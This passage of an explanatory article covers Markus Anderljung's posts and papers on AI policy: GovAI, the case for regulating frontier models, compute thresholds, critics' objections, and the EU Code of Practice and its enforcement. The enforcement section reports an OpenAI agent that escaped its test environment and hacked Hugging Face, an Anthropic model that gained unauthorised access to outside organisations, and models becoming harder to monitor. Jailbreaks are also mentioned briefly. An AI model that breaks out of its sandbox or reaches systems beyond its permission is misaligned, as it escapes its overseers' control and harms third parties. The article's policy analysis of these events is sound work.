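# Markus Anderljung's commentary on AI policy on X

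## Anderljung's work and what he posts on X

Markus Anderljung is Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit think tank that studies how governments and companies should handle increasingly capable AI. On X, as @Manderljung, he summarises research, explains new rules and comments on AI companies' promises. He posts mostly about regulating the most capable AI models, a subject on which he has also written papers, advised the British government and helped draft European rules.

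GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 and, according to GovAI (2026), was one of the first AI policy think tanks. It later worked from Oxford, moved its UK office to London in April 2025 and has since opened a permanent office in Washington. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spending of $11.9 million that year, about double the 2024 figure. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Longview Philanthropy support it.

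Anderljung leads GovAI's research. An older author page, Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*, lists him as GovAI's Head of Policy, and before that as its Deputy Director and a consultant at EY Sweden. He was also seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, where he advised on the UK's regulatory approach to AI, according to his GovAI staff page, *Markus Anderljung*.

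His most direct part in rule-making came in Brussels. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with them. The European Commission split the drafting discussions among four working groups, and its AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs who ran them. Anderljung was a vice-chair for the part on the most capable models. (In his own post announcing the Code he wrote "one of the co-chairs"; GovAI uses the lower title.)

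Anderljung helped write the Code that he explains in his posts. He also comments on AI companies' safety policies, and GovAI, where he works, says it gave some of those companies feedback on such policies during 2025.

"Frontier model" is one of a few terms that recur in nearly everything Anderljung posts. It means a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. "General-purpose" means that one model can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract, unlike software that only reads X-rays. Anderljung has not kept to a single definition of the frontier. The summary of *From Principles to Rules*, a later paper on his GovAI page, defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under that definition, a model can stop counting as frontier when its rivals overtake it, even though it has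 not become any safer. The first definition, which is based on danger, is the one that fits most of his argument for regulation.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and how many weeks they will run. Much of its appeal to regulators is that they can use this estimate to decide which models to look at before anyone has tested them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. In January 2024 Anderljung called compute "one of our better proxies of model capabilities" and added that such thresholds would need refining.

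A safety framework is a company's written policy on how much risk it accepts and how it will stay below that level. Companies use different names for these documents, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework".

### The surviving posts

The text of his posts survives mainly on one page, *@Manderljung Markus Anderljung*, from the social media analytics firm LunarCrush. The stored copy dates from 16 February 2026. Its posts range from January 2015 to 15 February 2026, the date of the last known post.

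LunarCrush's record of his posts is incomplete and damaged. It lists posts that were still drawing attention when the page was compiled, and readers without a subscription see dashes in place of many numbers, including years. Most question marks and commas are missing, as are some apostrophes. Threads are incomplete too. One surviving post from September 2024 opens with "Secondly", but the point before it is missing. The dates also need care, since the opening post of his July 2023 thread on regulation is dated nine days later than the posts that follow it. The automatic labels are unhelpful because they list "in the" among his topics and count his frequent use of "frontier" as mentions of a financial asset of that name.

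The page also includes posts by other people. The post with the most engagements, 365,000, is someone else's launch post for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anderljung only reposted a related announcement. Someone else also wrote the call for project proposals with 253,600 engagements, which he shared with a comment.

Without the repeats and the strangers, about 100 distinct posts by Anderljung remain. A rough sort gives this:

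| Kind of post | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, articles and data | 57 | Thread on the cost of data centres in the UAE, January 2026 |
| Actions of governments | 16 | Thread explaining the EU's Code of Practice, July 2025 |
| Actions of AI companies | 12 | Two posts on who will control Anthropic's board, July 2023 |
| Replies to other users | 9 | Answer on when the Code requires an updated risk report, February 2026 |
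| Other remarks on AI | 3 | The Nobel prizes of 2024 |
| Recruitment and GovAI news | 2 | Call for research applicants, February 2026 |
| Not about AI | 1 | Question to a placebo researcher, 2015 |

The 57 posts in the first row cover only about 18 works, because each post in a thread counts separately. About 13 of those works came from Anderljung or others at GovAI. The rest include two pieces by the research group Epoch AI and a few legal analyses. These counts suggest that he uses the account mainly to share research he wrote, supervised or employs people to write, along with commentary on related news.

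That reading calls for some caution, because threads launching new papers tend to be shared and are therefore more likely to be archived. Replies are rarely shared widely, so nine is surely too low a count for them. The posts are also unevenly spread over time. Twenty-two of the hundred come from the first six and a half weeks of 2026, while none come from 2020, 2021, 2022 or the four months from mid-August to mid-December 2025. Those gaps are not evidence that he stopped posting. The sample can show that he wrote a given thing at roughly a given time, but not how often he posts or which subjects he avoids. It would show a change of mind only if posts from before and after the change happened to be archived.

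LunarCrush shows engagement figures only for posts above 10,000, and five of his clear that bar:

- the July 2023 thread on why frontier models need regulation (25,500)
- the May 2024 thread on how society can adapt to AI capabilities that have already spread (15,400)
- a post on the White House executive order of October 2023 (11,600)
- the February 2026 call for applicants to GovAI (10,900)
- the November 2023 thread on outside scrutiny of AI companies (10,100)

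The page does not define "engagement", so its figures are better for ranking his posts than for judging how many people read them. Three of the five posts announced papers he had co-written. In the hiring call, he wrote that GovAI's research team had been growing by 50% a year for a few years and that he was keen to keep this up. GovAI's reported figures support this for the latest year, 2025, when the team grew from 11 researchers to 17, or 55%. GovAI plans to grow the team by another 25–50% in 2026.

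### How he presents a paper

Some of his posts on research are very short. On 9 January 2026 he wrote that Nvidia's share of AI chip sales had fallen from 90% one January to 70% one September (both years are missing from the archive), with Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Trainium chips catching up. A second post linked to the data, a new Epoch AI dataset. Sales are measured in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power, so the percentages describe Nvidia's share of the computing power sold. Its share of revenue could change quite differently if its chips cost more for the same power. Anderljung named the unit without explaining it, as he often does with terms that specialists know.

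A thread from three days earlier shows his method more fully. He first asked whether it is cheaper to build AI models in the United Arab Emirates than in the US, and answered that it seems not to be. He then asked why, if costs are about the same, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI are investing billions there. After that he named the source, a technical report by his colleague Amelia Michael. She is a Research Scholar who, according to GovAI's *Amelia Michael*, previously worked on AI and industrial policy at the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

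In the next post, Anderljung explained that Michael had modelled the total cost of ownership (what an owner pays to build and run a facility) for one hypothetical data centre placed in each country. With one-off costs spread over the years of use, the two annual totals were within 1% of each other. Anderljung called them "basically indistinguishable given uncertainty".

He then explained the differences behind the near-tie. Permitting takes half as long in the UAE, and construction is cheaper there, largely because building workers earn about $6 an hour, compared with $76 in the US. Labour is only one of many costs, and others favour the US, so he was right to give the total before the wage gap, which sounds decisive on its own.

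In the last surviving post, Anderljung returned to the puzzle and suggested four "possibilities". The UAE may subsidise the projects, for example with cheap electricity. Companies may expect costs to fall as the country builds more renewable power. They may want investment from the UAE in return. Or they may be hedging against delays at home.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, dated 22 December 2025, supports the main finding in Anderljung's post. Its summary gives one of the numbers that the archive had blanked out, the hypothetical data centre's power draw of 100 megawatts, but not the permitting times in months, the number of cost categories or the market price of electricity. Michael's explanations for the companies' interest are close to Anderljung's four, and she hedges them in the same way. The one slight difference is that she writes of "business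 opportunities unlocked by investments", which is broader than getting money from the UAE.

His opening question is less precise than the research. Michael estimated the cost of a data centre, but the cost of building an AI model also depends on researchers' pay, data and training efficiency. Someone who read only the first post would take from it a claim about models that the report does not make.

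The surviving posts also leave out the US's advantages. Michael finds that the US has cheaper energy, a more hospitable natural environment and a stronger domestic data centre industry. The cheaper energy is surprising and helps to explain how the totals can end up level. The archive drops posts from the middle of other threads, so Anderljung may well have covered these advantages, and it would be unfair to fault him for the omission.

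More seriously, the post reduces GovAI's caveats to "given uncertainty". GovAI says that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE, that public data were sparse, and that the estimates are "best treated as provisional". Its model also ignores any difference in how long large data centres wait for a grid connection.

That omission turned out to matter. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, published its own cost model and concluded that "time to power", the speed at which a data centre gets running, matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimated that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. A company should be willing to pay at least double the US price for power to start a year sooner. An investor can learn very little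 from a 1% gap in annual costs when delay has so large an effect.

So delays, the last of Anderljung's four guesses, may be most of the answer to his puzzle. The evidence doesn't settle it, because the Carnegie Endowment ranks the US and the UAE together at the top of its table, largely for the speed of their projects. Speed explains why companies would choose either country over a slower one, but it is a weaker explanation for why an American company would go abroad, unless its project at home is stuck in a queue.

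After renewed strikes between the US and Iran, The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that Gulf governments were still committed to building. But Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expected the big American cloud companies to hedge by spreading their data centres around. He warned that without their long-term commitments, the Gulf's largest projects could end up as expensive buildings full of empty servers.

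## Why he wants frontier models regulated, and what critics answer

Anderljung made his main case for regulation in a thread on 10 July 2023 announcing a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models before one causes a disaster.

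Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills have improved suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Developers cannot test a general-purpose model for everything it might do. Users also find new abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to other software.

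Developers also struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on the market. People keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training. Developers often cannot tell from a request whether it is harmful, because writing a company newsletter takes the same skill as writing propaganda.

Finally, capabilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse them than build them. Rivals also catch up quickly. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that beat it. When Meta shared the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of LLaMA with approved researchers, users posted them online within a week. Thieves could also take a model before its developer releases it.

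In the thread, Anderljung stressed that these problems interact. A model may spread widely before anyone notices what it can do, and by then its developer can no longer add safeguards. Rules for particular sectors, such as power plants, would leave much of this danger unaddressed because they bind known, mostly law-abiding users, not criminals who obtain a copy of the model. Anderljung and his colleagues therefore want rules for development and release as well as use.

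"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper Anderljung co-wrote, proposes three building blocks. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would learn what companies are doing through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would also need a way to make companies comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licensing.

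Under the proposed standards, a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it and restrict its release according to the risk. A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that helps design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users. A developer would not release a model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own. After releasing a model, the developer would carry out lighter risk assessments, perhaps every three months.

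Licensing is the most demanding option. A developer would need official permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug, and perhaps also to train one. The case for licensing training is that thieves can steal an unreleased model and that companies use models internally before release. But the authors warned that licensing might burden developers too heavily at the time, since no general-purpose model yet appeared dangerous enough to justify it.

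The case for regulation rested on a forecast because the authors thought it too risky to wait for proof. Governments need time to set up a regulator, and AI was advancing fast.

### Sudden abilities and how to measure them

Some researchers doubt that abilities really appear suddenly. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as developers make it larger. Its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Testers who count only perfect answers will see a sudden jump, even though the share of correct digits rose steadily.

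On 12 December 2023 Anderljung posted about research making this point, calling it a "great result which makes a lot of sense". He added that capabilities might be easier to predict than earlier work had suggested, but were still very hard to predict. The archive does not include his explanation. The white paper already contained two responses to the same argument, which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had made.

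One answer is that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. A self-driving car, for example, either crashes or doesn't. The other is that researchers don't know in advance which gradual measure will predict the ability they care about. If a model gets a maths problem wrong, it isn't clear whether it is closer to success when its answer is numerically close or when it made only one wrong step.

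The second answer is stronger, but it changes the argument. If the difficulty lies in choosing the right measure, better research could reduce it, and developers could then predict some dangers. Research on the bare model would still not reveal what people later learn to do with it. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much step-by-step prompting helped.

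That example comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a Lawfare article by Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek. Korinek also co-wrote the white paper, which has the same main title.

### A power to stop a release

By the time the article appeared in January 2024, a White House executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed this but said it was unclear what the government could do if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The president's emergency powers and some powers of other agencies might apply, but Congress had not designed any of them for this purpose.

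Anderljung repeated the point in his thread on the article, which he called "a bit more opinionated" than the paper and said included things the two had changed their minds about. He does not specify which in the surviving posts, but the article is plainly firmer in places. The paper did not recommend which agency should be in charge, whereas the article proposes a new federal body, possibly inside the Department of Commerce. For the riskiest systems, it suggests that companies might have to present a "safety case", meaning evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, so the regulator would not have to prove the system unsafe.

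Anderljung and Korinek also named developments that should change the rules. If smaller, openly available models came to dominate, regulators might need to focus on how people use them. If AI turned out less risky, governments should lighten the regulatory burden. If progress slowed, they could wait for harms to appear before responding.

### Training compute as a starting point

Regulators also need to decide which models to cover. In the thread, Anderljung called training compute a "useful starting point". He and Korinek explained in the article that it is only a starting point because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

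Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. They liked such a threshold because it is simple and because companies that can afford so much computing can usually afford to comply. But they expected increasingly dangerous models to fall below a fixed threshold as better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Someone could also take an open model from below the threshold and train it further. As one remedy, they considered a threshold that falls over time according to a formula.

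Their worry has proved correct. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The white paper had suggested that an initial blanket exemption below 10^26 "could be appropriate", and a regulator who kept that exemption would have exempted most of the year's Claude models.

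The 10^26 threshold may still cover the very largest models. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, another user pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models exceeding it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been proposing a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. A tenfold cut over the three years since the white paper is equivalent to dividing the threshold by about 2.2 every year. If efficiency keeps improving, 10^25 will go out of date too. McCandlish also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding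 up research.

A different solution is to regulate large developers instead of individual models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. A company such as Anthropic would then stay covered however little computing each model needed. The white paper had allowed for this in a footnote, which says that a government could license either an activity or the organisation that carries it out. But a small company with very efficient methods could escape regulation. Anthropic's proposal combines the two ideas by applying a compute threshold only to large developers, but it has the same gap.

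Compute therefore still works as a way to decide which models to examine first, as Anderljung described it in 2024, but no longer as a way to decide which ones are safe to ignore.

Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as another possible metric. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A regulator also could not tell from it which dangerous skills a model has, so the problem of unexpected capabilities would remain.

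### Why not leave it to the courts?

People often asked Anderljung why tort liability, which lets injured people sue for damages, could not solve these problems. In a post on 25 May 2024, he answered that liability should complement regulation. He, Matthew van der Merwe and Ramakrishnan had written an article describing liability as a possible "stopgap" against irresponsible development until governments had robust rules in place.

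The reasons for wanting both appear in his other work. In November 2023 he shared Senate testimony by the legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold, who warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. Anderljung and Korinek thought Congress would probably have to pass new legislation before courts could hold companies liable for reckless releases. The white paper's rules were meant for harms so serious that remedies afterwards would not be enough. For example, a court can collect only what a bankrupt company has left, and compensation cannot reverse the harm from a pandemic.

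Liability can reach a company whose model falls below a compute threshold, which makes it a more useful complement to the threshold now than it seemed in 2024.

### Howard's objections

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard published a long critique, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), on the day of Anderljung's thread. It began as a review meant to find weaknesses in the white paper, which Anderljung and his co-author Jade Leung of OpenAI had shared with him in draft.

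Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A developer can only keep the model private and offer the public a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study how it works and use it to build better ones. Howard fears that if AI becomes extremely powerful, those few people could become more powerful than any state. He thinks licensing would add to the danger, because newcomers would need permission from a board that established companies might capture.

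Howard also argues that governments cannot stop models from spreading. A model is a set of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Hundreds of companies could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train their own, and volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers over the internet. To prevent such pooling, governments would have to monitor personal computers. He thinks the rules would shut the public out of the best models, while rich companies, governments and criminals would still get them.

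He would regulate how AI is used instead. People who do harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Some connections would need safety checks first. He also wanted open models, so that many more experts could find threats and build defences.

Howard's weakest claim is that developing a model cannot be harmful because harm comes only from use. He expects models to be stolen, and thieves will not obey rules about use. Security requirements during development are one of the few ways to make theft harder. His argument that "we have time" also looks weaker now. He cited an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, but McCandlish, according to IT之家, now expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research.

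The objection about power is harder to answer. Howard was wrong to suggest that the white paper ignored it, since Anderljung and his colleagues listed concentration of power, abuse by governments and capture by industry among the risks of their plan. They proposed action against abuses of market dominance, support for wide access to low-risk systems and compliance subsidies for smaller organisations. These measures might increase competition, but the public would still lack full access to the most capable models, which was Howard's worry.

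In posts of 11 July 2023, Anderljung wrote that companies should often release powerful, poorly understood models through an API first. An API lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers, so the company can change the model if it causes unexpected harm, "similar to how cars with defects can be recalled". He expected that releasing a model openly would make sense later, once people understood it better, it did not seem too harmful and it had fallen sufficiently behind the frontier. In the meantime, he added, outside auditors and regulators would need access too.

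LunarCrush's archive does not show whom Anderljung was answering, and the posts do not mention Howard. They still partly answer him, because the public would eventually get full access to each model. But the public would always be behind, and Howard was concerned about who controls the newest models.

### The opposite complaint

Other readers thought the white paper's proposals were too weak. One reviewer on an online forum called them unambitious, complaining that the paper only half-heartedly suggested licensing and did not discuss when developers should stop a training run. The reviewer argued that penalties after the fact are inadequate if a single violation might kill everyone.

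Anderljung replied on the forum that he favoured something like licensing or advance approval for releases, and ideally also for decisions to train particularly risky models. Cloud companies, for example, might check whether customers buying large amounts of computing power had a licence. He thought the world needed "the more intense versions of what's proposed in the paper". He was less sure about the timing, because the safety requirements a regulator would impose were still so undeveloped.

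He said that papers with many authors often have weaker recommendations, especially on contentious topics. He accepted this because he saw the paper's main value in bringing together people from many organisations to call for regulation. He also thought that it could backfire if industry called loudly for strict rules, since the public might suspect ulterior motives.

His X thread therefore presents a milder position than the one he held. The stricter position is more vulnerable to Howard's criticism because it gives the licensing authority more power and requires checks on who buys computing. Still, checking a cloud company's largest customers is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone's gaming computer.

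### Preparing for models that spread anyway

Announcing a Foreign Affairs article with Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, in August 2023, Anderljung wrote that regulation "won't be enough" and that society should prepare for wide access to capable models. In May 2024 he posted a thread on a paper about societal adaptation, which means reducing harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. The paper distinguishes ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful use. If an AI model could help someone design a pathogen, for example, the threat of prison might deter that person, DNA manufacturers could refuse to make its DNA, and doctors could limit an outbreak with vaccines and treatments.

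He gave two reasons for this approach. First, restrictions on a model's capabilities are often a "blunt tool", because they block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses to discuss software vulnerabilities, for example, is less useful to the people fixing them. Second, as development costs fall, more developers can build models of a given capability, until controlling capabilities alone becomes "infeasible". He pointed to the number of models larger than GPT-3 that developers had deployed since its release.

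This concedes much of Howard's point about spread. Both men expect dangerous capabilities to reach people who will misuse them, and both want stronger defences in places such as biology labs. They disagree about whether delay is useful. Howard thinks restrictions mostly hold back the people who would build defences, while Anderljung's approach is to use the delay to prepare. According to the white paper, rivals commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years, which is enough time to patch important software but perhaps not to change how every DNA manufacturer screens its orders.

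Better algorithms could shorten that time. backslashN took Anthropic's figures as a sign that computing clusters too small for governments to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. If that is right, licensing large developers will only briefly delay the spread of each new capability, and governments will have to build defences before they know exactly which capabilities they are defending against.

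## His comments on government action in the EU, the US and the UK

Anderljung's most detailed surviving posts on government rules are about the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which he helped write. In a thread on 10 July 2025, the day the European Commission published the Code, he called the chapter "a lean but effective framework". The chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk.

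Three chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the chapter with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Anderljung thought it unusual for independent experts to do this work. He added that more than 1,000 companies, officials, campaigners and others had given input on the Code.

### What the Code requires

A company that follows the chapter starts with a safety framework, in which it sets its own limit and must, as Anderljung put it, "pre-define when risk is acceptable". According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users can get round safeguards.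 The company must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and mass manipulation.

Anderljung wrote that this "accords with current best practice", and pointed to companies' existing safety frameworks. But the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and its glossary defines state of the art as going beyond best practice. A company that copied a typical rival's policy could therefore fall short of the requirement.

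Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. During development, it can use lighter, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount.

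The company then sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only flattering results. Companies publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

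After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. Anderljung's example was a model involved in "significant loss of life or property", but the company must report even a single death, within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

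The chapter also covers who is responsible inside the company. The drafters treat it as sufficient if a board committee or similar body oversees the risks and the executive who monitors the safety work does not also run research or product development. Anderljung also mentioned a "healthy risk culture", "such as by not retaliating against employees raising concerns". This protection is weaker than it sounds, because companies have to promote a healthy culture, but non-retaliation is only one of seven examples of what that might look like.

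In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged that legal protection for whistleblowers was limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. The office has since launched one, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

In the surviving posts, Anderljung doesn't mention the chapter's rules against model theft, a risk he and his co-authors had worried about in 2023. Companies must be able to keep out attackers including a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They no longer have to protect a model this way once they let anyone download it.

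### Finding independent evaluators

Companies must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip this evaluation if its model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if the company makes reasonable efforts to find evaluators but cannot.

A company might use the second exception as an excuse. On the day the Code came out, Anderljung replied "Yep" to a post by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, which is missing from the archive. He added that companies need to make "early search efforts", for instance through a public call, and promptly notify the evaluators they identify. A company that still finds no evaluators has to justify this in its Model Report.

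Under these conditions, a company can't claim that no one qualified was available if it never searched. But the public call is only an example of a suitable search, and a company could hold one that offers too little time or money to attract qualified applicants. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the company had really tried.

### When a released model gets more computing power

On 15 February 2026 Anderljung replied to Joshua Achiam and Noam Brown of OpenAI, whose side of the conversation is also missing. He explained that models above a compute threshold fall under the EU's rules, and that a company must update its Model Report if a change sufficiently undermines its argument that the risk was acceptable. One such change is "increasing inference", meaning that the model uses more computing power to answer a request.

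Many models do better when they can reason for longer or try a problem several times, neither of which adds to their training compute. Suppose a company finds that its model breaks into a well-defended test network in 5% of attempts, and its framework accepts anything below 20%. The company later launches a premium mode that makes 20 attempts and keeps any that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. That is above the 20% limit, so the argument for releasing the model no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed.

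Because the company is changing its product deliberately, it would have to repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report before launching the premium mode. If customers instead discovered the trick by running the ordinary model 20 times, the company would have a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report after finding out. If the company had originally tested 20 attempts and shown that the risk was acceptable, it might not need to update the report.

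Anderljung's summary is accurate, since an increase in inference compute is one of the listed grounds for an update. The weakness is that the company is the first to judge whether its own argument still holds. As a partial safeguard, companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. A model trained with less computing power than the threshold would normally be exempt from these duties, however much people gave it afterwards.

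### Is it "lean but effective"?

Anderljung helped draft the Code he called "lean", and some companies disagreed with that description. During the drafting, industry lobbyists objected that assessing their frameworks every six months would divert safety engineers into paperwork. Meta refused to sign the finished Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. Even Siméon Campos, who admires the Code, called it "very comprehensive" in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*.

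The drafters did cut it down, though, from 16 commitments on safety and security in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to ten in the final chapter. Framework assessments are now due every 12 months unless something important changes sooner. Merging commitments doesn't necessarily reduce the work, but companies were already familiar with much of it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with companies' published policies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures.

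Their finding supports "lean" more than "effective". If leading companies already do most of what the Code requires, it will change their behaviour less. It will then mainly make it harder for them to drop those practices when competition gets tougher, and push less careful companies to adopt them.

The burden also depends on how many companies the rules cover. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10^25 operations. They suggested several remedies, including changing the threshold. But raising it too far would be risky because a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

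Critics who think the EU's approach is too weak worry mostly about verification. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

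Anderljung is closer to these critics than his slogan suggests. In their statement, he and his fellow drafters called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" but also asked the Commission to "dramatically increase" funding and staffing. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people days before enforcement began. Without much more help from elsewhere, that unit will struggle to check long technical reports from companies that employ thousands.

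### Who signed, and what the EU has enforced

On 30 July 2025, Anderljung posted that Google would sign the Code and that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, had done the same. Two days later, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed.

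The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, as it explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

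On 12 July 2025 Anderljung noted that the duties would start on 2 August but that the AI Office could not issue fines until 2 August 2026. The EU kept the date for fines but changed other parts of the timetable. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

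The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

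The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

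Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Companies that sign the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious cyberattacks involving their models. But the Code is voluntary and cannot give the AI Office powers it doesn't have under the Act. If the exemption applies, a company could fail to keep these commitments without breaking the law. Licensing the training of models, an option in the 2023 white paper, was meant to cover this stage.

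In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether these affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

### American rules without new laws

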